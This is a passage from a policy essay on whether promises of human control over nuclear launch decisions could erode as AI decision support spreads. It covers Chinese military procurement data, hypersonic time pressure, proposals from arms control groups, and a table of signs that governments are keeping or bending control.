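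The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about what the military wants in general, but weaker evidence about nuclear command, since China would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were a 10 percent chance that such a project existed, and a one in ten chance that a real project would appear in the published requests, finding nothing would lower the chance that it existed only to about 9 percent.

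The article is inconsistent about time pressure. It says militaries don't feel pressed to save time in nuclear war, then warns that gliding hypersonic weapons cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The flight calculations support the second claim for a president who waits for radar confirmation and wants to launch the silo missiles before they are hit. Both claims can be true if the pressure on a president doesn't reach the people who buy software, and the procurement record so far suggests that it mostly hasn't.

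### How a promise could bend

A government could do exactly what it promised and still lose most of the promise's benefit. In the glider attack on the silos, the president has two minutes between radar confirmation and the last safe moment to launch. If software had already assessed the attack, chosen a response and drafted the order, a president who said "yes" in those two minutes would satisfy the American, Chinese and Indian statements. The president might even satisfy the broad promise of 2022 if officers had watched the software work.

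The aircraft experiments suggest that even a hurried approval has some value, though a president would have less to check the advice against. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball worries that algorithms will give commanders under pressure menus of options that omit the more creative ways out. A president is less likely to think of telephoning Moscow if nobody suggests it.

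Other governments can't check whether a state is keeping its pledges. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that international limits on AI would be hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risk by limiting themselves. This is realistic, but a government can quickly lift limits it has set for itself, and it could do so secretly in a crisis without breaking any treaty.

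In peacetime, the evidence favors the first of these two views. Leaders have had decades to automate retaliation, promises of human control have survived a change of American president, and the known purchases are for warning and analysis. But none of this shows what a frightened government would do, and the states with the strongest motives to automate have made only vague promises of human control, or none.

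### Signs to watch for

Most proposals from arms control groups in 2026 try to make the pledges specific enough that violations could be identified. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". In September, Kimball proposed a formal commitment, ideally binding, by the major nuclear-armed states. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear use, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) had suggested that states decide exactly how much human control they require and set red lines.

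Moving away from prompt retaliation would probably help most, because it removes the deadline that makes a hurried approval likely. It is also the hardest change to achieve, since Washington and Moscow have kept the option of prompt retaliation for decades and China seems to be acquiring it. Firebreaks require no change in doctrine, but each side would have to trust that the other had switched its own on.

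Outsiders could learn from how governments respond to such proposals. The table lists some signs to look for in budgets, testimony, exercises and official texts.

| What to watch | If leaders mean to keep control | If the promise is likely to bend |
|---|---|---|
| AI for missile warning | They buy it | They buy it |
| The step from warning to launch order | A person writes and enters the order | Software prepares the order and a person confirms it |
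| Confirmation of an attack | Officers still check satellites and radar separately | One program's combined assessment is enough |
| Exercises | Leaders practice waiting and sometimes refuse | Leaders nearly always approve the recommended option |
| Spending on forces | Submarines, mobile missiles, spare command posts | Faster launch from fixed silos |
| Official wording | Governments define the steps a person must take | References to warning and advice disappear |
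| A serious crisis | Governments add checks | Governments drop checks or hand out authority to fire |

The first row covers AI for missile warning because it gets the most attention and is the least useful for distinguishing the two cases. A contract to connect warning software to the system that transmits launch orders would distinguish them much better. Outsiders cannot read North Korea's budgets, so the best sign there may be whether it tests a way of sending launch orders without its leader, as the Soviet Union did with a command rocket in 1984.

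Exercises could reveal the most, and governments could report on them without giving away war plans. They could publish how long leaders took to decide, how often they declined to launch, and how often they rejected the software's recommendations. If a president had approved every recommendation in twenty exercises, most of them in under a minute, the phrase "human in the loop" would be accurate but offer little reassurance.
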